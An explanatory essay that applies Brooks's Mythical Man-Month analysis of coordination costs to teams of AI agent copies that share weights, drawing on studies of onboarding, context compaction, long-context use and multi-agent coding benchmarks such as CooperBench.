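# Which Sources of Coordination Cost Apply to Many Copies of One AI Model

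## What does adding a worker cost, and what does a copy of a model share?

Coordination cost is the time and effort that team members spend on working together rather than on the task itself. It is a large part of why ten people rarely do ten times the work of one. Researchers have long studied it in human teams, and it now also matters for AI because developers set many copies of one model to work on a single project. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI ran around 10,000 AI agents at once in the group that produced the final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Copies of one model have the same general knowledge and habits, which no human team has. But each copy works from its own limited stretch of text, so it is not obvious which of the usual costs they avoid.

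The best-known account of those costs comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's Operating System/360 in the mid-1960s. The system was late, took more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) traced the troubles of large programming projects to the division of labour. The title refers to the unit in which managers estimate jobs. A job of 12 man-months costs the same in wages whether three people work for four months or twelve people work for one. But Brooks argued that people and months are interchangeable only when workers can divide a task and never need to talk, as in picking cotton. For software he proposed what people now call Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later."

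### Four costs and how they grow

In the 1995 chapter *Propositions of The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks lists three kinds of work that adding people creates: dividing the task again, training the new people, and extra communication. For a comparison with AI copies, it helps to use the categories of onboarding, differing mental models, communication, and partitioning limits instead. These four have different causes and grow differently with the number of workers, n.

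Onboarding means giving a new worker the knowledge needed to contribute to a particular project. Brooks includes the technology, the project's goals, the overall strategy and the plan of work. Each new worker must learn these individually, so the total onboarding effort rises in proportion to the number of people who join.

A mental model is a worker's understanding of the project, including its goal, its design and its unwritten assumptions. Onboarding makes workers' mental models more similar but not identical. Brooks (1995), in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, recalled perhaps half a dozen cases in which a company moved a project from one laboratory to another. Every time, the new team in effect started over, despite having good documentation, some well-advanced designs and some members of the old team. He attributed this to breaking up a team that had fused. Whatever the exact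 cause, the old team evidently shared something that its documents did not contain. When mental models differ, people redo work, and the design loses what Brooks calls conceptual integrity, meaning that it no longer reads as the work of one mind.

There is no standard formula for how this cost grows, but a toy calculation can illustrate it. Suppose each worker independently has a 95% chance of reading an unstated requirement as the designer meant it. The chance that everyone reads it correctly is then about 60% in a team of ten and about 8% in a team of fifty.

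A team of n workers contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to communicate, since each worker has n − 1 colleagues and each pair is counted once. Four people make six pairs, fifty make 1,225, and the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's group would make about 50 million. The formula is an upper limit for talk between pairs, and a team can stay far below it if most members don't need to know what most of the others are doing. On Brooks's OS/360 project, every programmer received all the project's material, in a workbook that grew to over 10,000 pages. The computer scientist David Parnas recommended instead that programmers see only the agreed interfaces of other people's modules. Brooks dismissed the idea in 1975 as a recipe for disaster, but conceded twenty years later that Parnas had been right.

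A partitioning limit is a bound on speed that comes from the work itself, because some steps must follow others or because the task cannot be divided cleanly. Brooks's example is pregnancy, which takes nine months no matter how many women are assigned to it. His software example is debugging, since a programmer often cannot find the next fault before fixing the last one. The limit does not depend on the number of workers, n. Computer scientists calculate it with Amdahl's law.

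Three of the four fit into one line. Let W be the man-months of work that a team can divide, s the months of work that it cannot, a the months of onboarding per worker, and c the man-months of talk per pair over the whole project. If the team shares everything evenly, the time to finish is

T(n) = s + a + W/n + c(n − 1)/2.

Total onboarding effort grows with n, but it only adds a fixed delay because the newcomers learn at the same time. The communication term keeps growing as W/n shrinks, so the project is fastest with about n = √(2W/c) people, and each person added beyond that slows it down. For example, with 12 man-months of divisible work, two working days of talk per pair (c = 0.1), and s and a left out, three people need 4.1 months, fifteen need 1.5 and thirty need 1.85. The team of fifteen already spends 10.5 man-months talking in order to do 12 man-months of work. Differing mental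 models have no term of their own, but they increase W by causing rework.

Conflicting incentives also reduce how much human organisations get done, for example when members leave the work to others. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) mentions this problem, along with coordination costs, as a commonly accepted reason why each person gets less done in a larger group.

### Brooks's late project

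Brooks illustrates his law with a task that a manager has estimated at 12 man-months. Three people are to finish it in four months, with a milepost at the end of each month. They reach the first milepost only after two months, and the manager must decide what to do.

Suppose that only the first part was harder than expected. Then 9 man-months of work remain, and finishing in the remaining two months takes four and a half people, so the manager adds two. One of the three experienced people has to train them. If that takes a month, the project spends 3 man-months (two learners and one teacher) on work that was not in the estimate. The other two experienced people do 2 man-months of work in that time, which leaves 7. Dividing the task among five people instead of three adds to this, because it wastes some finished work and lengthens the testing. At the end of the third month, five trained people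 therefore have one month to do more than 7 man-months of work. Brooks concludes that the product comes out just as late as if nobody had joined.

Brooks's figures do not quite support that conclusion. With nobody added, three people need three more months for the remaining 9 man-months and finish at the end of month 5. With two added, five people need 1.4 months for the remaining 7 man-months and finish at about month 4.4. The two dates coincide only if redividing the task and the extra testing take another 3 man-months, and Brooks gives no figure for either. He also considers adding four people, which just meets the deadline if training is the only added work, and a more pessimistic case in which the whole estimate was too low by half, so 18 man-months remain and the manager adds six people. The book leaves the calculation for that last case to the reader, and the result supports his conclusion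 even less.

| What went wrong | People added | Finish if nobody joins | Finish, counting only training | Further losses that would cancel the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First part underestimated | 2 | month 5 | month 4.4 | 3 man-months |
| First part underestimated | 4 | month 5 | month 4 | 7 man-months |
| Whole estimate too low | 6 | month 8 | month 4.8 | 29 man-months |

The last row assumes that one experienced person can train everybody in a month, as Brooks does in his own case with four newcomers. The enlarged team would finish no earlier than the original three only if it lost 29 of the 45 man-months that nine people put in between month 3 and month 8, nearly two thirds. That could happen in a badly run project, but Brooks writes that it will happen "without a doubt", and the example doesn't support so strong a claim. The example does show convincingly that two extra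 people contribute far less than their wages suggest, and that whether they contribute anything depends on the hidden losses in repartitioning and testing.

### How well the law holds up

Brooks himself said he was "oversimplifying outrageously" when he stated his law. McConnell (1999), in *Brooks' Law Repealed?*, thinks even that description is too generous to the law. He calls the assumed month of training absurdly conservative, since three people can hardly produce enough work in two months that a newcomer needs a whole month to learn it. He also questions which date "later" is measured against, because projects overrun their first estimates by so much that people who seem to join too late often have half a year to become useful. McConnell grants that every project reaches a point after which adding staff does harm, but he puts that point later than Brooks does.

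Neither man had much data. Open-source projects provide a lot, because their public records list every change (a "commit") with its author and date. Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, counted commits in five-day windows across 164 projects and found that output grew as the number of active developers to the power of about 4/3. At that rate, doubling the developers multiplies output by about 2.5. The effect appeared mainly in projects with at most 30 or 40 contributors.

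In 2016, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found the opposite in 58 projects with more than 50 contributors each. According to Maillart and Sornette, the study found that commits per team member scaled as team size to the power −0.75, so doubling a team would raise its total output by less than a fifth.

Both groups first blamed the choice of projects for the disagreement. Gut and Goldman (2024) tested this in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* by running each group's method on the other group's projects. With the Scholtes method, 130 of 159 projects from the Sornette sample showed falling returns. With the Sornette method, 55 of the 58 projects from the Scholtes sample showed rising returns. The disagreement therefore came mostly from the methods, and Gut and Goldman found a bias in each. Sornette's group had apparently dropped statistically weak slopes, which tend to be the ones near zero.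 Scholtes's group had kept the opening days of each project, when one or two people may upload a lot of older code and appear far more productive than they are.

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and colleagues, 2022) sampled 201 projects from across the whole range of team sizes, from 2 members to 1,711, and left out the very largest commits. It also controlled for how many colleagues' code each developer edits and how much of the editing is on other people's code. In this analysis, doubling a team goes with a drop of 22% to 30% in output per member. This is probably the best single figure available, although it is a correlation and *Oops!... I did it again* (2025) has since re-examined the analysis. The drop is much milder than Brooks's law implies, because the doubled team still produces 40% to 56% more in total. None of these studies looks at what happens when people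 join a project that is already late, so they don't test the law in its strict form.

Two details matter for AI copies. Gote and colleagues found that developers are markedly less productive when they edit code that others wrote, apparently because they didn't see how that code came about. Sornette and colleagues offer an explanation of rising returns that doesn't depend on teamwork. A few people do most of the work in open source, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. A team of copies should gain little from this effect, since no copy is more talented than another.

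### What copies have in common

The programmers in these studies have different training and habits, and they have also seen different parts of the project. A figure such as 22% combines the effects of both differences. Copies of one AI model have the same training, but they can still have seen different parts of the project.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Its weights are the numbers that training sets, and the model that Zarov and colleagues trained has 120 billion of them. The weights determine the model's general knowledge, skills and habits, including how it tends to name variables. Ordinary use doesn't change them, so a model that works on a project all day stores nothing about the project in its weights.

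A copy is one running instance of the model. Each copy has the same weights but its own context, which is the text it is working from: its instructions, the files it has opened, messages from other copies, and its own earlier output. The context has to fit into the context window, which is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that a copy can take into account at once. If a fact about the project is in neither the weights nor the context window, the copy has to look it up or do without it.

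Forking a copy means starting a new one from its full context. At that moment the two have identical weights and context, a closer match than any two human colleagues have ever had. They diverge when they receive different instructions or open different files, and they can diverge even on identical input, because models usually choose each token partly at random.

Compaction replaces older parts of a copy's context with a summary to free room. The summary leaves things out, so two copies that forked from the same history and then compacted it separately may have kept different details. Neither has a record in its context window of what it dropped.

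The organisation that Zarov and colleagues built is a clear example of this arrangement. A copy acting as chief executive hires up to eight specialists, such as a data engineer or a quantitative analyst, all running on the same weights. The researchers write an agent's behaviour as π(a | θ, c), the probability of an action a given the weights θ and the context c. Since θ is the same throughout, the data engineer and the analyst behave differently only because of c, which contains a role description and whatever each has read since, and because of chance, as with forks.

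The same notation can be used to classify each coordination cost. If a cost arises because workers differ in general knowledge and habit, it belongs to θ, and shared weights remove it. If it arises because workers have seen different things, it belongs to c. Shared weights don't reduce that cost, so the team still has to get text from one context into another. Limits on partitioning belong to neither, since they come from the task. The other costs may well divide between the two, as Brooks's list of what a newcomer must learn suggests. The weights hold most of what a new copy needs to know about a widely used technology, but the project's goals, strategy and plan of work are in its context only if somebody has put them there.

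## Does a new copy need onboarding?

A new copy already has most of the technical knowledge on Brooks's list for newcomers. The model acquired this general skill once, in training, and every copy has it in full. However, the training data has a cutoff. Anthropic's specification page *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 for that model, so a library change made that March is new to every copy.

The rest of the list (goals, strategy and plan of work) is project knowledge, and even the project's code often leaves some of it out. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) gives examples: why a retry limit is set to a particular value, which approach the team tried and rejected, and which part of the system is only a prototype.

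In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent on a benchmark of specialised codebases, where it solved 19.1% of the tasks. When they gave it the source of every piece of code that the correct solution depends on, the rate rose by about a fifth, to roughly 23%. Adding the agent's own written summaries of that code raised the rate by another 4.8% in relative terms, or about one percentage point.

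Some of the remaining failures probably happened because the model, DeepSeek-V3.2, is no longer a strong one. But one case the researchers examined is hard to blame on lack of skill. The agent had to write a function that sets up a document search engine. Its code ran without errors but failed every test. One reason was that this project wraps both the user's query and the stored passages in the same template before comparing them, and the agent had left the passages unwrapped. No document states this rule. A very thorough reader could have inferred it from the code that handles queries, so "hidden" is slightly too strong a word, but the agent never looked because nothing suggested that anything was missing.

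A team can give a new copy project knowledge through its context, by forking an experienced copy or giving a fresh one something to read, or through its weights, by training the model further.

### Forking an experienced copy

A fork inherits context, including details that nobody has written up, such as a fix that failed, the error message it produced, and the reason for dropping a design. Nobody has to write notes for the fork, and it can start work with almost no delay.

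It is also cheap. Providers can store the results of processing a text and reuse them when another request begins with exactly the same text. CometAPI's *Sekilas tentang GPT-6 Astra*, a reseller's overview of an OpenAI model, lists $10 per million tokens for new input and $1 for stored input. Bringing 10,000 copies up to date on 200,000 tokens would therefore cost $20,000 at the full price, and about $2,000 if the copies shared stored text. Fresh copies get the same discount as forks if they all open with the same notes, word for word.

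Inheriting the parent's whole context also has drawbacks. If the parent has used 700,000 tokens of a 1,050,000-token window, every fork has only 350,000 left, and much of the inherited context may be irrelevant to the fork's own task. The fork also inherits the parent's mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, describes a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent that has accepted a wrong intermediate result deep in a long run has little ability to notice it and go back. A human newcomer sometimes exposes such a mistake by asking a naive question, but a fork is less likely to do so because it starts with the parent's context. That context is copied only when the fork is created, so anything the parent learns later has to be shared separately.

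### Starting fresh from written notes

Suppose instead that someone has collected 200,000 tokens of design notes, decisions and important source files. Zarov and colleagues use a reading speed of 15,000 tokens a second, based on measurements of their own 120-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a new copy reads the whole collection in about 13 seconds. Brooks assumed a month of training in his example, which is about 576,000 working seconds, so the copy is some 43,000 times faster. The onboarding term a in the formula for T(n) becomes negligible. A larger model may well be slower, but at a tenth of the speed it would still finish in a little over two minutes.

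A copy has to read again at every fresh start, while a person trains only once. Someone who trains for a month and stays for two years spends about 4% of that time on onboarding. A copy that reads for 13 seconds before each ten-minute task spends about 2%, only half the person's share. With one-minute tasks, the copy spends a larger share than the person.

Compaction adds more processing, because it rewrites the context and the copy then has to process the new version in full. Writing the summary takes far longer than reading it. At the 50 tokens a second that Zarov and colleagues assume for writing, a 5,000-token summary takes 100 seconds to write, while reading it takes a third of a second. Onboarding a copy therefore mostly takes the time of whoever prepares the material, unlike onboarding a person, which mostly takes the learner's time.

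Two studies found no clear evidence that written onboarding material makes coding agents more successful. Many software teams now keep a file of instructions for AI agents in their code repository, usually named AGENTS.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents on real programming tasks with and without such files. Files written by a model lowered the success rate by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other, while files written by the project's developers raised it by 2.4%. None of these differences was statistically significant, and both kinds of file raised costs by more than 20% on average. The agents followed specific instructions, such as unusual coding conventions, but general overviews of the repository didn't help them. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found no measurable gain in correctness, although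 with three repositories it could only rule out gains larger than 10 to 15 percentage points.

This result doesn't show that copies can do without project knowledge. An overview tells a copy what it could work out from the code, so we would expect it to add little. Gloaguen and colleagues also had a model rewrite the task descriptions in their new benchmark to include expected behaviour and precise specifications, because many of the originals were too vague to test. That was sensible for a benchmark, but the new descriptions supplied much of the intent that a worker would otherwise have to learn through onboarding. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether notes help after the hard part of onboarding has been done.

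Gaps in notes cause problems in practice. In the study *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one participant who builds software-engineering agents described asking a colleague why some code looked the way it did, and added that "the model has no way to ask". Notes also go out of date. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* argues that an agent needs a small set of project-specific facts that it can't derive from the code, and that these facts are useful only while they are current.

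### Training the project into the weights

The third possibility is to train the model further on the project's code, documents and records of past work. The team does this once, and afterwards no copy has to take time to read the material or use space in its context window for it.

Whether training is cheaper than having each copy read the text depends on how often copies start. If training costs F and each fresh read costs r, training pays for itself after F/r starts. A read of 200,000 tokens costs $2 at the full price above, so a training run for $10,000 (an invented figure) would break even after 5,000 starts. A group of 10,000 copies would pass that number the first time they all started. At the stored-text price of 20 cents per read, breaking even would take 50,000 starts.

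This calculation favors training because it assumes that the trained copies have nothing left to read. A project's technology changes slowly, but its plan of work may change every day, and each change makes the trained knowledge less accurate until the next training run. Training also can't supply what the training material lacks. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* points to a method that trains coding models on bugs specified by tests. That method can use the intent expressed in the tests, but a project's reasons and rejected alternatives mostly aren't recorded in its tests or code.

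If a team trains one copy on the user interface and another on the database, it ends up with two models, θ₁ and θ₂ in the notation of the first section, instead of one shared θ. Costs that come from differences in θ can then return. The team can avoid this by giving every copy the same update, but somebody must first gather the material for all parts of the project. Customers can't always train a model further. For example, CometAPI lists further training as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra.

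### How well a copy uses what it has read

Reading 200,000 tokens in 13 seconds helps a copy only if it can then work with them. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argued that models weren't good enough at handling long contexts to use as many tokens in one window as a group of copies uses across several.

Simple retrieval has improved a lot since then. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered overall scores by 24.3% on average, but by only 8.5% for the steadiest model, Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the average drop reflects models whose windows were too short, since the researchers cut the middle out of inputs that didn't fit. Scores fell most on retrieval and question answering, and less on code understanding. A few months later,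 OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.3% on a test in which the model must pick out one of eight similar items from a text of 512,000 to a million tokens, up from 73.8% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Onboarding usually takes more than retrieval, because the newcomer has to combine facts from different places. *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with four tasks. In one, the model gets 700 memos and has to find the 15 that contradict something established elsewhere in the collection. None of the contradictions is visible in a single memo. GPT-5.6 Sol got the complete list right in 44% of cases when it read everything directly, and in 100% when software let it treat the memos as files and run programs over them. The same software lowered its score from 58% to 42% on a task that required finding every person who met several conditions. Across all four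 tasks, it averaged 60% when reading directly and 68% with the best software. One wrong item makes the whole answer wrong, and the study didn't include GPT-6 Astra. Still, two of the tasks used only 100,000 to 120,000 tokens, far below what current context windows accept.

*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) found a similar pattern: several leading models did well on basic tasks at 128,000 tokens, but their performance dropped sharply as the tasks became harder. *General Decision Models* (2026) found that three models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, made least use of evidence in the middle of the input, even with inputs of at most 16,000 tokens. So I read the 13 seconds as the time it takes to put knowledge into a copy's input, and Brooks meant more than that by training.

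### When the project is larger than the window

The repositories behind the tasks in Gloaguen and colleagues' new benchmark average 3,337 files. At 1,000 tokens per file, which is a plausible guess, that makes 3.3 million tokens, about three times the context window of GPT-6 Astra. A copy could read all of it in under four minutes but couldn't hold it all in context at once, so it has to choose which files to open and, on a long job, compact what it has already read. *Slipstream* (2026) describes compaction as routine in current agent systems, which typically start it well before the window is full because performance declines as the context grows.

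Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, measured how much working from summaries hurts an agent's performance on tasks that involve operating simulated apps. An agent that kept its full history succeeded in 84.1% of runs, and one that worked from summaries succeeded in 76.8%. They traced 35 failed runs back to the action that caused the failure. In 29 of them, the agent was carrying out a specific entry in the summary, and in 25 of those 29, the entry was either unsupported or contradicted by what the agent had observed. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend the movie titles that the friend had asked for. In the summary, this became an instruction to send the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had.

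So compaction adds false information as well as dropping true information, and the copy that continues can't tell a recorded fact from the summariser's guess. The size of the effect may not carry over to larger jobs, because the experiment was small-scale. Even without compaction, the agent's input peaked at around 12,500 tokens on average.

A test in *CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows no sign that a model works much better from its own summaries than from another model's. The test kept the working model, GLM-4.7-Flash, fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% of 200 coding tasks with its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, and 49.0% with those of a third model. With 200 tasks, the five-point gap could partly be luck. Training the model to do the task and write the summaries together did help, raising success by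 5.5 and 6.6 points for two models on the same benchmark. This training improves the general skill of handing work over to oneself, without adding project knowledge to the weights.

### Does copying carry tacit knowledge with it?

Tacit knowledge is expertise that people have but don't put into words. *Hivemind* (2026) quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's description of it, "we can know more than we can tell", and gives workplace examples such as awareness of past failures and a team's own conventions. If copying preserved this kind of knowledge, most of the problems with notes would disappear.

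Dwarkesh Patel's *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) argues that a firm will be able to duplicate its best AI worker with "skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact", whereas today's firms struggle to hire and train talented people. Because the cost of training is spread over thousands of copies, the firm can also afford to give them very deep expertise, including close knowledge of every system and codebase it relies on. Patel extends the argument to whole teams that have worked well together. He gives the essay only a 25% chance of being roughly right. Since it is about future AIs that can do basically anything a human can, evidence about today's models can't refute it, but can show which assumptions the argument depends on.

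Patel's claim is already true for general skill. A model's sense of what good code looks like is tacit in Polanyi's sense, and every copy has it. Whether a copy also has project knowledge depends on where the experience is stored. Years of work on a system change a human expert's brain, while a current model's work changes only its context. A fork copies that context intact, including the parts that nobody has written down, and a firm could fork a whole team at once. Brooks's relocated projects would have benefited from this, since the new laboratories effectively started over.

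But a context holds very little experience by human standards. A copy that writes nonstop at 50 tokens a second fills a million-token window in about five and a half hours, and sooner if it also reads files. Anything older survives only in summaries and notes, with the losses already described. So today a firm can duplicate an AI worker's training and its last few hours on the job. Patel's examples of leading Google engineers are attractive because copying them would duplicate ten years on the job, but that would require getting the experience into the weights.

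Patel expects something like this to happen. He describes a central AI that uses summaries, direct exchange of internal representations or changes to the weights to absorb what its copies learn. He also expects specialised copies made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Those copies would have different weights, so the firm he imagines would lose some of the sameness that makes copying attractive. A team copied to a new project keeps its skills and habits, but none of its members knows the project yet.

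### Would longer windows, memory or continual learning finish the job?

Longer windows would help most with the 3.3-million-token repository, where a copy currently has to leave things out, but they may also make the model perform worse. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-context and short-context versions of two families of open models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, and the long-context versions did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons. GPT-6 Astra's results make me doubt that this is a serious obstacle for the largest developers. Knowledge that nobody wrote down is a more stubborn problem. Participants in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* reported that loading more of the repository didn't recover it and could obscure what mattered.

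External memory is information stored outside the context window and fetched when needed. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows in its coding product, and can search earlier windows for details the notes missed. Zarov and colleagues similarly let their agents recover their own history from before a compaction. With such a record, compaction no longer destroys information, and the remaining risk is that a copy doesn't search for what it needs. The agent with the unwrapped passages, for example, never noticed a gap.

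Jiang and colleagues' remedy is to make copies practise. Their system deletes the body of an existing function, has an agent rewrite it, and compares the two versions on test inputs. Where the results differ, the agent records what it had misunderstood. The system attaches that lesson to the relevant code and automatically shows it to any agent that later opens the code. This beat the best competing method by 16.7% in relative terms. It seems the most promising option here because one copy's practice can onboard all the others. However, it needs a correct version to compare with, so it can reveal conventions the code already follows, but not why the team chose them or what the team plans to do next.

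Continual learning, in which a model's weights keep changing as it works, would come closest to how people learn a job. It would end the repeated reading and could eventually supply the years of experience that Patel's argument depends on. But if each copy learns from its own work, the copies' weights start to diverge on the first day. The developer could instead pool the lessons and give every copy the same update. That would keep the copies identical, but they would still have to share new knowledge as text between updates.

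Neither version covers a decision that exists only in a manager's head. Some teams in the practitioner study have agents pause when required knowledge is missing, so that a developer can find the person who has it and turn the answer into instructions. That conversation tends to be repeated for each human newcomer, but it has to happen only once for copies, as long as someone keeps the answer where the next copy will see it.

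## Do copies form the same picture of the project?

Two workers can read the same notes and form different ideas of what they are building. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks treated this as the gravest danger in system design because he ranked conceptual integrity above every other quality of a design. He argued that a system should leave out some good features rather than contain many good ideas that don't belong together. His example is the cathedral at Reims, where eight generations of builders each gave up some of their own ideas to keep the design whole. Most other European cathedrals mix styles because later builders tried to improve on earlier plans.

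Brooks concluded that a design has to come from one mind, or from a very few "agreeing resonant minds". Large systems also need many people to build them, and he saw two ways to meet both needs. One is to separate architecture, meaning everything the user sees, from implementation. In a clock, the face, hands and winding knob are architecture, while the mechanism behind them is implementation and can differ from one clock to the next. Brooks learned the value of this separation when he ignored it on OS/360. Ten architects offered to write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. A manager with 150 programmers promised to write them on time, and Brooks gave him the job. The specifications were three months late anyway and much worse. Brooks estimated that their flaws added a year to debugging.

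His other method is the surgical team, an idea he took from Harlan Mills. One chief programmer, the surgeon, designs and writes a whole segment of the system. The other nine people on the team support the surgeon, for example by building tools, editing documentation or checking the surgeon's work. When the surgeon and a colleague disagree, the surgeon decides. Two hundred people can then work on a system while only the 20 surgeons have to agree on its design, and an architect above them keeps that design consistent.

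### Would copies count as agreeing minds?

Copies arguably meet Brooks's demand better than any human team. If the weights alone determine how a copy names a variable or reports an error, every copy does it the same way, and the copies don't have to negotiate a house style. They also have no wish to leave a personal mark on the project.

These shared habits make two copies likely to agree on any one detail, but less likely to agree on all the details of a design. If a detail has two reasonable options and the model picks the first with probability p, two copies with the same context make the same choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is 90.5% when p is 0.95. Two programmers with equally firm but opposite habits would match only 9.5% of the time. But a design has many such details. If there are twenty and the choices are independent, the two copies agree on all of them only 14% of the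 time, or 67% of the time if p is 0.99.

A developer can remove most of this randomness by making the model always choose the most likely token. This guarantees agreement only if both copies work from the same text. On a divided project, one copy has read the menu code and the other has read the database code, and what each has read shifts p, possibly in opposite directions.

*Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) argues that actions carry implicit decisions. An agent that draws a bird, for example, chooses its colors even if nobody specified them. Walden Yan, who co-founded Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin, imagines two agents cloning the mobile game Flappy Bird, with one building the background and the other building the bird. The first misreads its assignment and produces scenery from Super Mario Bros. Giving both agents the original request and the full record of earlier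 work would prevent that mistake. But the bird and the background could still have different visual styles, because neither agent sees what the other is doing.

This argument also applies when the agents are copies of one model. Giving both agents the full earlier record amounts to forking them, and the trouble comes from decisions the forks make afterwards.

Wes McKinney, a software developer who runs many coding agents at once, applies Brooks's ideas to his own work and also says that separate sessions may produce contradictory plans, which a person then has to reconcile. But he uses models from several companies, so his experience doesn't show how much better copies of a single model would do.

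### A default value that nobody settled

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) describes a case in which two copies of one model worked on Jinja2, a program for filling in templates such as web pages. Jinja2 has a filter that groups items by an attribute, for example users by city. One copy had to add an option called case_sensitive, with a default of False so that "CA" and "ca" would count as the same city, as they already did in Jinja2's sorting filter. The other copy had to add an option for listing the groups in reverse order. Both options belonged in the same few lines of code, and neither copy could see the other's instructions.

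The agents exchanged ten messages totalling more than 3,000 words, nearly all about which lines each would edit. To avoid a clash, the second agent planned to include both options in its own version, and it reported case_sensitive with a default of True. The first agent had set the default to False, and neither agent noticed the difference.

If three users' cities are "CA", "ca" and "CA", the filter returns one group of three people with the first agent's default and two groups with the second agent's. With two groups, a page that expects one entry per city shows California twice.

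True was a reasonable guess, because the old filter treated "CA" and "ca" as different and that default would have left existing templates working as before. Programmers sometimes match the neighbouring feature and sometimes preserve old behaviour, and the model presumably learned both conventions. Only the first agent had instructions that settled the choice. Khatua and colleagues point out that one message stating the default would have prevented the failure, but the second agent had no reason to ask about a value it didn't know was in question.

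### How often pairs fail

CooperBench has 652 tasks of this kind, drawn from 12 open-source libraries. In each task, two agents work in separate workspaces, each building one feature, and can message each other at any time. Software then merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. The features are always compatible, but in 77% of tasks the reference solutions change the same code. Khatua and colleagues paired each model with itself, so the partners shared weights. For comparison, they had a single agent build both features.

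| Model | One agent builds both features | Two copies build one each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

These percentages come from the study's counts of solved tasks. They put the loss at a little over 40% for the two leading models, which is slightly less than the "roughly half" in the study's conclusion but still large for copies with identical skills and habits.

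Letting the agents communicate made no significant difference to their success, although they spent up to a fifth of their steps on it. Communication did help them avoid conflicting edits. Merge conflicts occurred in 29.4% of runs that opened with a plan and 51.5% of runs that didn't. Khatua and colleagues conclude that the agents can coordinate where to edit but neglect what the code should do.

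The agents' instructions may be partly to blame. Every agent's prompt included instructions to prevent merge conflicts and agree on exact line ranges, but none to agree on default values or behaviour. An agent that writes 3,000 words about line numbers is therefore roughly following its prompt. Khatua and colleagues report that improving the prompt helped only marginally, but the improvements they describe also mostly concern where and when to edit.

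The researchers also read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly announced what it was doing and the other carried on as though it hadn't. Broken promises accounted for another 32%, and unanswered questions and other poor communication for the remaining 26%. To avoid the first kind of failure, an agent had to remember that its partner's code, which it couldn't see, would soon be part of the same program. This is a different task from predicting the partner from its own habits, which one might expect a copy to do and which makes the 42% surprising.

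A smaller experiment on 46 tasks varied the size of the team. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is inevitable if each extra agent adds another feature that can fail. If each agent's part succeeded independently, the two-agent result would imply success rates of 57% for three agents and 47% for four. If instead every pair of agents had to fit together, and each pair did so independently, the rates would be 32% and 10%. The measured rates lie between these predictions, so mismatches between agents apparently caused some of the larger teams' failures, in addition to failures of individual parts. The sample is too small to support further conclusions, and all these models date from 2025.

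### One writer and many helpers

In 2025, Yan advised using a single agent that works through the whole task in order. He expected collaboration to improve as agents became better at communicating with people. Ten months later, *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reported partial progress. Swarms of agents that all write code in parallel still saw little real use, but Cognition had success letting one agent make all the changes while others contributed advice and criticism.

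This is close to Mills's surgical team, where only one person writes the code. One useful helper is a reviewer that checks Devin's code. Yan says it finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, about 58% of them severe, and works best when it starts with none of the writer's context. Like a human newcomer, it can question something the writer accepted because of a mistaken instruction, and its context isn't filled with hours of irrelevant history. Different pictures of the project therefore help when one copy checks the other's work, though they cause problems when both write. Yan gives no numbers for a reviewer that shares the writer's context, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

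One writer is slow on a week-long job. In March 2026, Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* introduced a main agent that divides a task among other agents working in parallel and resolves conflicts between them. Yan admits that making such a team coherent took more effort than the company expected. The managing agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and they assumed the other agents had the same context as they did. The second mistake suggests that a copy doesn't automatically account for how little another copy has seen. Zarov and colleagues also saw single-owner plans become more common in their organisation of copies.

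In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) tested a structure they named after Brooks's surgical team. A coordinator divides a web application among specialists, passes results between them and assembles the product. Most specialists talk only to the coordinator, so the number of links grows in proportion to n rather than n². The name is a little misleading, because Brooks's surgeon avoids dividing the problem, whereas here several specialists each write a part and only the coordinator has an overview.

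Before testing this structure, Wu and colleagues had ordinary teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, with every agent running the same Kimi model. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, which they call the optimal team size. This is an odd measure to minimise, because total tokens kept rising as teams grew, and eight agents used more than one agent did for the same application. Wu and colleagues didn't measure in this experiment whether the eight agents built a better application.

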